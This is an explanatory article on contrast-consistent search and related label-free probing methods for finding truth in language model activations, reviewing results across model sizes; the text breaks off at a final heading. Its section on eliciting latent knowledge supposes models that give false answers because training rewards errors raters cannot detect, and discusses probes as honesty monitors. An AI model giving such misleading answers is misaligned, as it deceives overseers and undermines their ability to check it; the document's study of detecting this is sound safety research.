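# How unsupervised truth discovery in language model activations changes with model size

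## Finding truth in a model's activations without labels

Unsupervised truth discovery methods search a language model's activations for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, without using examples that a person has labeled true or false. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested on six models and ten datasets in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS looks for a readout that confidently classifies a statement and its negation in opposite ways, as a measure of truth should. The inventors of these methods wanted them to still work on models more capable than the people checking them, so it matters whether the methods improve or deteriorate as models grow.

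### Activations, layers and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's activations, which many papers call hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each list holds 3,584 numbers.

Burns and colleagues use the example question "Are cats mammals?" An experimenter can write it out twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and run both texts through the model. The experimenter then compares the model's activations, which are lists of numbers, at the last token of each text, where the model has processed both question and answer. The activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". They may also differ because one text is true and the other false, if the model computes something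 that tracks truth. There is some reason to expect that it does, because a passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, and a good predictor of text can use this.

A probe is a small classifier that reads such a property off the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

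Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. Training a probe with labels means adjusting w and b, but not the language model, until true statements get high probabilities and false ones low probabilities.

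Probing was in use before researchers applied it to truth. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical properties in word vectors, and he lists reasons for caution that also apply to probing for truth. A probe may memorise its training examples. One check is to train it on random labels, which it can match only by memorising, and see how much better it does on the real ones. The gap tends to be large for linear probes and small for more flexible ones. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it to produce its answers.

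*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) nonetheless describes probes as a standard tool for monitoring models in real time, since reading activations that the model has already produced takes almost no extra compute.

### Kinds of model, and what size measures

Much of the early evidence on label-free methods comes from model designs that few large models now use. In an encoder-only model, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, each token's activations can depend on the text to both its left and its right, and the model is trained to fill in hidden words. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-J, is trained to predict the next token, and the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Experimenters who probe decoder-only models therefore usually read the activations at the last token, because those at tokens before the answer can't carry information about it. An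 encoder-decoder model, such as T5, has one module that processes the input and another that generates the output.

Burns and colleagues tested two encoder-only models, three encoder-decoder models and one decoder-only model. Decoder-only models have since become dominant. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this mostly to the success of the GPT models, rather than to any lack of capability in encoder-decoder models.

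Comparisons of model size also depend on whether the models are encoders or decoders. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matching pairs of encoder-only and decoder-only models on the same data, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Encoders did better at classification and decoders at generating text. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder, even after the decoder had received extra training as an encoder. A graph that plots DeBERTa, an encoder, and GPT-J, a decoder, against size would therefore mix the effects of size and architecture.

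Training after the first stage could plausibly also change how a model's activations encode truth, so a base model and an instruction-tuned model of the same size are different test cases. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes both kinds of model at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Alibaba's team trained the instruction-tuned versions on over a million example responses, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded qualities including truthfulness and helpfulness.

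Parameter count itself is the number of adjustable weights in a model. The cleanest setting for studying it is the suite of decoder-only models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built for the purpose. Every size saw the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. Here are six of the eight sizes, where width means the length of each list of activations:

| Name | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width |
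|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 |

Width grows at every step here, but depth does not, since the 1.0B model has fewer layers than the 410M one. Depth also drops in Qwen2.5, from 36 layers at 3 billion parameters to 28 at 7 billion. The sizes in the names can also be misleading for small models, because nearly three quarters of the 70M model consists of embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving embeddings out when measuring size, whereas Wu and Wei count them.

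Outside a controlled suite, models differ in training data as well as size. Alibaba trained Qwen2 on 7 trillion tokens and its successor, Qwen2.5, on 18 trillion, so two models with nearly the same parameter count can have been trained on very different amounts of data. When a result changes between a small model and a large one, the cause may be width, depth, data or a combination. Width matters for probes in particular, because a wider model gives a probe trained with labels more activation values to use and gives a search without labels more directions it could settle on.

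### Why do without labels

For questions people can answer reliably, such as questions about cats, it makes sense to collect labels and train an ordinary probe. This doesn't work for questions that nobody can answer reliably. Burns gives the example of a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes very good at predicting future ones. Its activations might encode a lot about what will happen, but no one could label next year's events to train a probe on them.

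The other obvious approach is to ask the model, but its training may lead it to give false answers. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open research group EleutherAI, explains that people often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text need not be the most truthful one. A chatbot trained for engagement may produce text that is compelling but false. If human raters reward answers that look right, training also rewards errors the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues point out that these problems come from what training rewards. Since a lack of ability does not cause them, a larger model may still have them.

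The general problem is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, set it out in 2021. A model's internal features may track what is really going on while its overseers see only part of the evidence, and the problem is how the overseers can find out what those features encode. The original report, as summarised in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), contrasts two ways a trained system might answer questions. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents. A "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence.

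Labels from people cannot always separate the translator from the simulator. Both give the same answer and fit the training data perfectly when the labeller is right, and the simulator fits the labels better when the labeller is wrong. The translator gives better answers only on questions where the labels are missing or wrong, and those are the questions the probe is needed for. ELK requires a method that works in the worst case, but Burns and colleagues took up the milder problem of finding what works on existing models.

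In 2022, Burns gave another argument for leaving labels out, which was that human feedback becomes unreliable once models surpass human ability, disrupting methods that depend on it. A label-free method avoids this problem because its procedure does not refer to what people know, so its success on questions people can check is some evidence that it will also work on questions they cannot check. He did not count methods that rely on the model's own answers as label-free, because those answers are largely predictions of what people would write.

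Burns also saw that the analogy might fail because the features inside the two kinds of model could differ, even if the procedure is the same. He guessed that the models of 2022 had only one truth-like feature, corresponding very roughly to "what a human would say is true". A superhuman model might also have one for what the model itself has worked out. Finding the only truth-like feature in a small model doesn't show that a method would pick the right one of two in a larger model. Burns thought there would be only a few such features and that further tests could tell them apart.

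A more basic objection is that label-free methods may work because truth is encoded simply, rather than because they avoid labels. If truth corresponds to a single clean direction, a labelled probe that prefers simple solutions should also find it, and should carry over from easy questions to hard ones. If truth has no such simple form, both methods will fail. On this view, success depends on how simply a model encodes truth, and avoiding labels is mostly useful as a guard against learning the labeller's judgments instead of the truth. The objection has force, but it does not cover the case that worried Burns, in which two features are equally simple and only one of them is truth.

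### Two questions and their measures

A label-free probe can fail for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The activations may not linearly separate true statements from false ones, or they may separate them well but the search may find some other property instead. Increasing model size could reduce one problem and worsen the other, so they need to be measured separately.

The supervised ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained with labels on the same activations, and it measures how readable truth is in them. Burns and colleagues fitted this probe with logistic regression, the standard method for the linear probe above. They drew at most 1,000 questions from each dataset and trained on 60 per cent of them, and a probe with more labels or a better choice of layer might exceed this ceiling. The probe also learns from its labels what the task is, for instance what counts as a positive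 review, while a label-free method has to do without that information.

Larger studies often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", and it is not the percentage of correct answers. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on, but scored close to 0 on negated versions between layers 4 and 10. The probes transferred well only in the middle layers, so a high score on one kind of sentence does not establish that a probe has found truth in general.

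By this measure, probes trained with labels detect truth more accurately in larger models. Wu and Wei trained such probes on up to a million short statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with the Marine Corps in place of the Army. With a probe that reads every layer, the error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 base model to 0.056 on the largest, or about 14 per cent for each doubling in size. In four other families, each doubling cut the error by between 7 and 24 per cent. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. Getting halfway from guessing to the probe's best level took 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters and 240 at 72 billion.

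A label-free method should be compared both with the ceiling and with the accuracy of asking the model directly. Zero-shot accuracy is how often the model answers correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, taking its answer to be whichever of "Yes" and "No" it assigns the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues also moved the cut-off until half the answers fell on each side. This method, which they call calibrated zero-shot, raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. The team first had to fine-tune its two encoder-only models on MNLI, because such models cannot easily answer questions in this way.

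The share of the ceiling recovered puts label-free and labelled accuracy on one scale. For balanced two-way questions, where guessing scores 50 per cent, it is

share = (label-free accuracy − 50) / (supervised accuracy − 50)

Averaged over five models, CCS scored 71.2 per cent and the labelled probe 83.7. The average excludes T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Chance is 50 per cent, so CCS achieved 21.2 of the labelled probe's 33.7-point gain over chance, or 63 per cent. Calibrated zero-shot achieved 51 per cent of that gain. These shares subtract chance because dividing the raw accuracies would give CCS 85 per cent and random guessing 60.

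The share is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 55 per cent, a change of one point in label-free accuracy moves the share by 20 points, so figures for very small models can vary widely for no meaningful reason. The share is most useful where the ceiling is well above 50 per cent and rising. Suppose that between a small model and a large one the ceiling goes from 80 to 90 per cent while label-free accuracy stays at 70. Truth has become easier to read, but the search is recovering a smaller part of what is there, so the share drops from 67 to 50 per cent.

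## How the label-free methods choose a direction

CCS starts from questions that each have two possible answers, only one of which can be right. The 2022 paper also contains two simpler methods, contrast PCA and bimodal salience search (BSS), which use the same pairs of answers but don't explicitly require a probe to give the two answers opposite labels. Contrast PCA searches for the direction along which the two answers' activations differ most, and BSS searches for one along which the differences fall into two tight groups.

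### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Burns and colleagues use the term "contrast pair" for a question written out twice, once with each answer, like the one about cats. The answers can also be words other than "Yes" and "No". For the review "I loved this movie", both texts ask about the sentiment, and one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". For news articles, which have more than two possible topics, the team offered the right topic and a randomly chosen wrong one, in random order. Writing these questions therefore required knowing the right topic, but the search did not use that information.

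The last-token activations at a chosen layer are written a+ for the text that ends in "Yes" and a− for the text that ends in "No". If the activations come from the encoder of an encoder-decoder model, the encoder's input must include the answer, because otherwise a+ and a− would be identical.

The most obvious difference between a+ and a− is the last word, and a search without labels could easily find a direction that separates "Yes" from "No". CCS therefore subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each a+, and the average of all the "No" activations from each a−. Suppose that along some direction, ending in "Yes" adds 10 to a text's score and ending in "No" subtracts 10, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. Texts that end in "Yes" then score 11 if true and 9 if false, and texts that end in "No" score −9 if true and −11 if false. If half the texts in each group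 are true, the group averages are 10 and −10, and subtracting them leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

The subtraction removes the last word and leaves truth intact only if "Yes" is right about half the time. If "Yes" is always right, every "Yes" text scores 11, the average is 11, and the subtraction removes truth along with the last word. If "Yes" is right nine times in ten, the true "Yes" texts score 0.2 after the subtraction and the false ones score −1.8. The variance that truth contributes falls from 1 to 0.36, so other properties can more easily outweigh it.

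Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that CCS may not be truly unsupervised if it depends on this balance. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to train probes on proposed solutions to school maths problems. When every training solution was correct, CCS and contrast PCA did significantly worse than on a balanced set. When every solution was wrong, they did about as well as on the balanced set or better, which surprised the team because the subtraction should have removed the truth signal in that case too.

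CCS then fits a linear probe to the centred activations. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p+ − (1 − p−)]²

confidence loss = [min(p+, p−)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the method adds a confidence loss, which increases as the smaller of the two probabilities moves away from 0. Both losses are needed, because a probe could bring the confidence loss alone to zero by giving every text a probability of 0.

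Suppose a probe gives p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both texts produces a total loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The lowest total loss for a probe that ignores the text is 0.20, which it reaches by always outputting 0.4.

The search starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step, so different runs can produce different directions. Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels.

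To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates that "Yes" is right:

p(Yes) = ½ [p+ + (1 − p−)]

In the example this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The final decision is simpler than this formula suggests. As Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out, p(Yes) is above 0.5 exactly when p+ is larger than p−, which happens exactly when

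w · (a+ − a−) > 0

The constant b cancels out, so only the difference between the two activations matters. CCS therefore only needs the true text in each pair to lie further along the direction than the false one, even if no single boundary separates all true texts from all false ones.

Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. They trained CCS on UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained to answer questions, using BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The encoder probe gave much more confident outputs than the decoder probe, but it was right only 52 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the decoder probe.

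### Settling the sign

Swapping p+ and p− doesn't change the value of either loss formula. If the probe in the example had given 0.2 to the "Yes" text and 0.9 to the "No" text, the loss would still be 0.05, but p(Yes) would be 0.15 instead of 0.85. CCS can sort questions into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group has the answer "Yes". Contrast PCA has the same ambiguity. It computes an eigenvector, and EleutherAI notes that eigenvectors have no fixed sign, so w and −w are equally good solutions.

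Burns and colleagues describe a way to determine the sign without labels. When the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so a statement that joins them with "and" must be false. The group the probe assigns to the joined statement is therefore the false group. This requires that the model's activations track the truth of compound statements and that the same probe can detect it there. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) uses such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

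Most evaluations use labels to choose the direction's sign. Burns and colleagues scored the predictions on each test set with both signs and kept the higher accuracy. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC.

Choosing the sign with the full test set gives an accurate probe little advantage, because a few labelled questions would usually be enough. If a probe sorts 90 per cent of questions correctly, a majority vote over three labelled questions picks the right sign 97 per cent of the time. For a probe that sorts only 55 per cent correctly, the same vote picks the right sign 57 per cent of the time, so the full test set supplies information that would be hard to get otherwise.

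Taking the better of two signs also inflates low scores, because it replaces any accuracy below 50 per cent with 100 minus that accuracy. A probe that gets 30 per cent of answers right therefore scores 70. If a set of random directions had accuracies spread evenly between 30 and 70 per cent, choosing the sign this way would raise their average from 50 to 60. Even coin-flipping on 400 test questions would score about 52 per cent on average.

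A fairer baseline than 50 per cent is the score of a random probe, an untrained probe with random weights whose sign is chosen in the same way as a trained probe's. Fry and colleagues measured an average of 63.9 per cent for such probes over three models and five datasets. On movie and product reviews with DeBERTa, random probes scored about 81 per cent. They would average 50 per cent without the choice of sign, because a random direction is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. A score of 81 per cent means that sentiment affects the activations so broadly that most directions pick up some of it.

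The search therefore contributes less than a comparison with 50 per cent accuracy suggests. In the same experiments, CCS averaged 71.1 per cent and a labelled probe 86.7. CCS recovered 57 per cent of the labelled probe's gain over 50 per cent, but 31 per cent of its gain over the random probe. The share of the ceiling recovered, as defined earlier, is still useful for comparing methods on the same model, although part of it comes from the activations and the choice of sign rather than from the search.

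### Contrast PCA and two-cluster search

Contrast PCA takes the centred difference a+ − a− for every question and computes the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. It puts questions with a positive score along this direction into one group and the rest into the other, without using the probabilities or the loss. Burns and colleagues reasoned that the two texts in a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so truth should account for most of the remaining difference.

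There is a further reason to expect this to work, which EleutherAI derived while developing an extension called VINC-S. For any direction w, let A be the score of the "Yes" text, w · a+, and B the score of the "No" text, w · a−. Contrast PCA picks the direction with the largest Var(A − B), and a standard identity splits this quantity into parts:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when A and B tend to rise together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Because the covariance is subtracted, contrast PCA favours directions that give the two answers opposite scores, as the consistency loss in CCS does. The two variance terms favour scores far from the average, much as the confidence loss in CCS does.

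Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1. Along a direction that encodes truth, B is the opposite of A, so their covariance is −1 and Var(A − B) is 4. Along a direction that encodes the subject of the question, which both texts share, B equals A, so their covariance is 1 and Var(A − B) is 0. If A and B are unrelated, Var(A − B) is 2. Subtracting B from A therefore removes what the two texts share and amplifies what flips between them.

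However, a direction can also be chosen for its variance alone. If A and B are unrelated but each has a variance of 3, Var(A − B) is 6, which is more than the 4 for truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reports a likely example in Llama-2-7B. Contrast PCA scored between 94 and 100 per cent on number comparisons, city locations and Amazon reviews when it used activations at the answer itself. With activations from one token later, at the full stop, it scored 56, 51 and 53 per cent.

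Truth was still easy to read from the activations at the full stop, but other directions had more variance. The second principal component classified the cities with 97 per cent accuracy and the reviews with 92, and the fourth classified the number comparisons with 94. Schouten and Bloem also tried a method that in effect drops Var(A) and Var(B) from the identity and keeps only the covariance. At the full stop it scored 93 per cent on the cities, 99 on the reviews and 93 on the number comparisons. This is good evidence that the variance terms caused the failure, at least in this model.

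Variance has another weakness as a guide, which led Burns and colleagues to BSS. A network could double the scale of its activations along some direction and halve the weights that read them in the next layer, and its behaviour would stay the same. The variance along that direction would quadruple, so contrast PCA might change its choice for no meaningful reason. BSS instead looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. With d = w · (a+ − a−), it minimises

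[Var(d, where d < 0) + Var(d, where d ≥ 0)] / Var(d)

If the differences are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, each side has a variance of 0.01, the total variance is 1.01, and the ratio is about 0.02. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying all the values by ten changes neither ratio. Unlike PCA, BSS has no exact solution, so it searches from several random starting points, as CCS does.

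### How much the CCS loss adds

In the 2022 results, contrast PCA and BSS averaged about 70 per cent and CCS 71, so the simpler methods achieved about 95 per cent of CCS's gain over chance. This close match suggests that most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs, which all three methods use. The averages exclude T0, a large exception on which contrast PCA scored 65 per cent, CCS 78 and BSS 79.

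Fry and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with three models and five datasets. It covers both halves of UnifiedQA, the encoder-only DeBERTa and the decoder-only GPT-Neo. These are average accuracies in per cent:

| Activations | CCS | Contrast PCA | Random probe | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
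| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 71.1 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 86.7 |

Here contrast PCA did slightly better overall. On GPT-Neo, the only decoder-only model, CCS did worse than a random probe, although a probe trained with labels reached 76 per cent.

CCS and contrast PCA had similar average scores but differed widely on particular datasets. On news topics with DeBERTa, CCS scored 50 per cent and contrast PCA 83. On Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, CCS scored 94 per cent and contrast PCA 77. The two methods also chose quite different directions. Fry and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Separate CCS runs had an average similarity of 0.78 to each other, but contrast PCA had a similarity of only 0.17 to CCS. So the CCS loss affects the choice of direction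 but doesn't reliably improve it.

To find out what CCS is really optimising, Fry and colleagues replaced its loss with a simpler one:

L = λM − (1 − λ)D

D is the average of [w · (a+ − a−)]², which measures how far apart the two texts in a pair are along the direction. M is the average of [w · (a+ + a−)]², which measures how far the midpoints of the pairs are from zero along it. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off between them. With λ = 0, the formula only rewards separation, as contrast PCA does. The values of λ that best imitated CCS were all 0.9 or higher, and the resulting directions had an average similarity of 0.63 to those of CCS.

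These values often did not give the highest accuracy. When the team chose λ for accuracy, the best value was sometimes near 0 and sometimes near 1, and average accuracy rose to 75.6 per cent. This choice required labels, so the result is not label-free, but it suggests that the balance used in CCS has no special connection with truth and that the best balance depends on the dataset and the model.

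Schouten and Bloem took CCS apart in a different way, by training probes with only one of its two penalties. They used five datasets on which CCS works well in Llama-2-7B, and averaged over 30 random starts. They also used a symmetric confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 1 as well as near 0. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Both penalties | Confidence only | Consistency only |
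|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish-English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| City locations | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the consistency loss from CCS lowered performance by at most 6 points, even though consistency was the method's original motivation. Removing the confidence loss lowered it by 26 to 35 points. The stated purpose of the confidence loss is to stop the probe from answering 0.5 for everything, but when Schouten and Bloem prevented this by other means, probes trained only on consistency still performed poorly.

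One proposed explanation is that many directions are consistent only because the activations hardly vary along them. Every text then gets a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1 whatever the texts mean. The confidence loss penalises such directions, so the search favours those with high variance. On IMDB reviews, probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 to the direction of greatest variance in the activations. Much of the CCS loss's effect is therefore to favour high variance, which contrast PCA does by design. This helps to explain why the two methods are about equally accurate on average.

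A low loss is also weak evidence that a probe has found a unique direction. When CCS is run twenty times on UnifiedQA, with each new direction forced to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the twenty probes have nearly the same accuracy. Excluding the first direction lowers accuracy only from 92 to 91 per cent. A probe with a low loss on its training pairs can also have a high loss on new ones. The loss on held-out pairs is sometimes above 0.20, the loss from always answering 0.4, even though most of the probe's answers are right.

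Twenty accurate directions may all correspond to the same feature. If every true statement had the activations (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one (−1, −1, ..., −1), a probe that used any single coordinate would classify every statement correctly. Probes using different coordinates would be perpendicular but would always give the same answers. Probes with equally low loss are a problem when they disagree on particular questions, because the loss provides no basis for choosing between them. High accuracy does not rule this out, since two probes that are each right 91 per cent of the time could disagree on up to 18 per cent of questions.

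### Steps that could depend on model size

Nothing in the formulas refers to the size of the model, but three parts of the procedure could work differently in a larger one.

CCS can overfit more easily when activations have more dimensions. Fry and colleagues trained on 600 questions per dataset, which gives 1,200 texts if each question appears in one format. When activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually give each text any score. It can then bring the CCS loss close to zero with almost any assignment of answers to the 600 questions, including a random one. In the Pythia suite, the number of dimensions passes 1,200 between the 410M model (1,024) and the 1.0B model (2,048).

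Beyond that point, a low training loss is weak evidence that the probe has found truth, even if it is the lowest of ten runs. More questions or a stronger penalty on large weights would reduce the problem. If an experiment uses the same 600 questions for every model, the search becomes less constrained as the models grow. Contrast PCA is less prone to this problem because it can't tune its weights to fit individual pairs, but it also has to estimate a direction in more dimensions from the same amount of data.

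Larger models usually have more layers that could be probed. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, although CCS did better on the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA. In GPT-J, adding distracting words after the answer lowers CCS's accuracy more at the last layer than eight layers earlier. This may be because the last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next token. Always using the last layer could therefore suit some models better than others.

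Picking the layer with the best score avoids this problem but requires labels. Canavan and colleagues, for instance, used the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems. Picking the best layer also favours models with more layers. If each layer's answers to 400 test questions were random and independent of the other layers' answers, the best of the 6 layers in Pythia's 70M model would score about 53 per cent, and the best of the 36 layers in the 12B model about 55 per cent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real advantage is smaller, but it could still look like a slight improvement with size.

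The ranking of features by variance may be the most important of the three. Contrast PCA depends on it directly, and CCS depends on it through the confidence loss. If true and false answers move further apart as models grow, both methods should improve. But if the two answers diverge faster on some other property, contrast PCA will pick that property instead, even if a labelled probe detects truth more accurately than before. The change could be abrupt, since the top principal component switches features as soon as one variance overtakes the other. Accuracy could therefore rise steadily over several model sizes and then fall to near chance at the next.

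## The first results, from encoder models to GPT-J

The 2022 experiment is a poor test of how CCS changes with model size. Its six models range from a few hundred million to 11 billion parameters, but they also differ in design and training. GPT-J, the only decoder-only model, had the lowest CCS accuracy of the six. That result was an early warning, because decoder-only models have since become the norm.

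### Six models and ten datasets

Burns and colleagues took their questions from ten existing datasets. IMDB and Amazon contain positive and negative reviews, and AG News and DBpedia contain texts on various topics. In RTE the question is whether one text implies another, and in QNLI whether a paragraph answers a question. In COPA the task is to choose the cause or effect of an event, in Story Cloze the ending of a story, and in PIQA the better way to do an everyday physical task. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. COPA supplied 500 questions, and each of the other datasets supplied 1,000.

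The wording of a prompt can change a model's answer, so the team phrased every question in 5 to 13 ways, depending on the dataset, with an average of about nine. Most of these prompts came from the developers of T0, one of the six models. The team trained a separate CCS probe for each dataset, using all of its prompts, and tested the probe on held-out questions.

An encoder-decoder model has two last layers, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. The team used activations from the half where CCS generally reached a lower loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

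The paper does not list the models' sizes. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and the UnifiedQA model has 11 billion. For the others, the table gives the size of the largest released version, which is an upper limit. The accuracies are percentages averaged over all datasets and prompts, and the last column is the percentage of the ceiling that CCS recovers.

| Model | Design | Parameters (billions) | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe | Share |
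|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder-only | up to 0.36 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 41 |
| DeBERTa | Encoder-only | up to 1.5 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 79 |
| GPT-J | Decoder-only | 6 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 42 |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | up to 11 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 62 |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder-decoder | 11 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 81 |

Accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with size across these models. CCS is 20 points more accurate on UnifiedQA than on the smaller RoBERTa, but 17 points less accurate on GPT-J than on DeBERTa, even though GPT-J has at least four times as many parameters. Even the labelled probe is 8 points less accurate on GPT-J than on DeBERTa.

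No two of the models differ only in size. The encoder-only models had extra training on MNLI, UnifiedQA had extra training on question answering, and GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are the best pair for comparing sizes, since both are encoders with the same extra training, and DeBERTa, the larger one, does much better. But DeBERTa also has a newer design, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

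T5 and UnifiedQA come closest to a controlled comparison, but of training rather than size. If both models had 11 billion parameters, they differ only in UnifiedQA's extra training. The labelled probe is 5 points more accurate on UnifiedQA than on T5, while CCS and contrast PCA are each about 11 points more accurate. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made right answers stand out more in the activations, as well as easier to read with labels. UnifiedQA's extra training included BoolQ, but that can't explain the whole difference. Choosing the sign afterwards keeps accuracy on any dataset at 50% or above, so BoolQ accuracy can rise by at most 50 points, which adds 5 points to an average over ten datasets.

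The table leaves out T0, which had already trained on every dataset except RTE. T0's calibrated zero-shot accuracy and its labelled probe's accuracy were both 90.5 per cent, while CCS scored 77.6. So CCS missed much of the available information even in a model that usually gave the right answer. A single CCS probe for all ten datasets scored 84.8 per cent on T0, possibly because a direction that has to suit ten datasets is less likely to track a property that stands out in only one. For the other five models, the same change raised the average by only 0.3 points.

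### How much CCS gained

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by an average of 4 points across the five models in the table. The averages come from 3,800 different test questions, and Burns and colleagues put the standard error from the choice of questions at no more than 0.8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck in that choice.

However, the average depends heavily on T5. CCS was 12.7 points ahead on T5 and 5.7 on GPT-J, but only about 2 points ahead on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, and 2 points behind on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain is just under 2 points.

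Both of the larger gains came on models with zero-shot accuracies below 60 per cent. A model can score this low because it does not treat the prompt as a question to answer, even if its activations separate right answers from wrong ones. A better prompt, such as one with an instruction to answer accurately, might have closed part of the gap. The experiment had no such baseline, so it shows only that CCS beats these particular prompts, not that it beats the best answer the model can give.

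The gain is also small for a method that people might one day use to check whether a model is honest. CCS was right only 71 per cent of the time, and it closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the labelled probe. However, the team aimed to find out whether the approach could work at all, not to beat zero-shot.

CCS's accuracy varied less with prompt wording than that of calibrated zero-shot. Across prompts for the same dataset, its standard deviation averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot. This may be partly because a single CCS probe was trained on all the prompts together.

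Other tests give better evidence that the probes detect something general. CCS probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately, so whatever they detect can't be peculiar to reviews. CCS also needed few examples, and sometimes a single contrast pair was enough for good accuracy. But that test used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each dataset, and finding that prompt requires labels.

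The team also tested whether CCS merely recovers the model's output. They used a version of DeBERTa without the MNLI training and put "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, so that the output at the last token should carry little information about the answer. CCS scored 93.7 per cent on Amazon reviews, while a method using the outputs scored 71.6. Reviews are an easy case, since even Fry and colleagues' random probes scored about 81 per cent on them. Still, CCS would be unlikely to beat the outputs by 22 points if it only copied them.

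### A prefix of absurd answers

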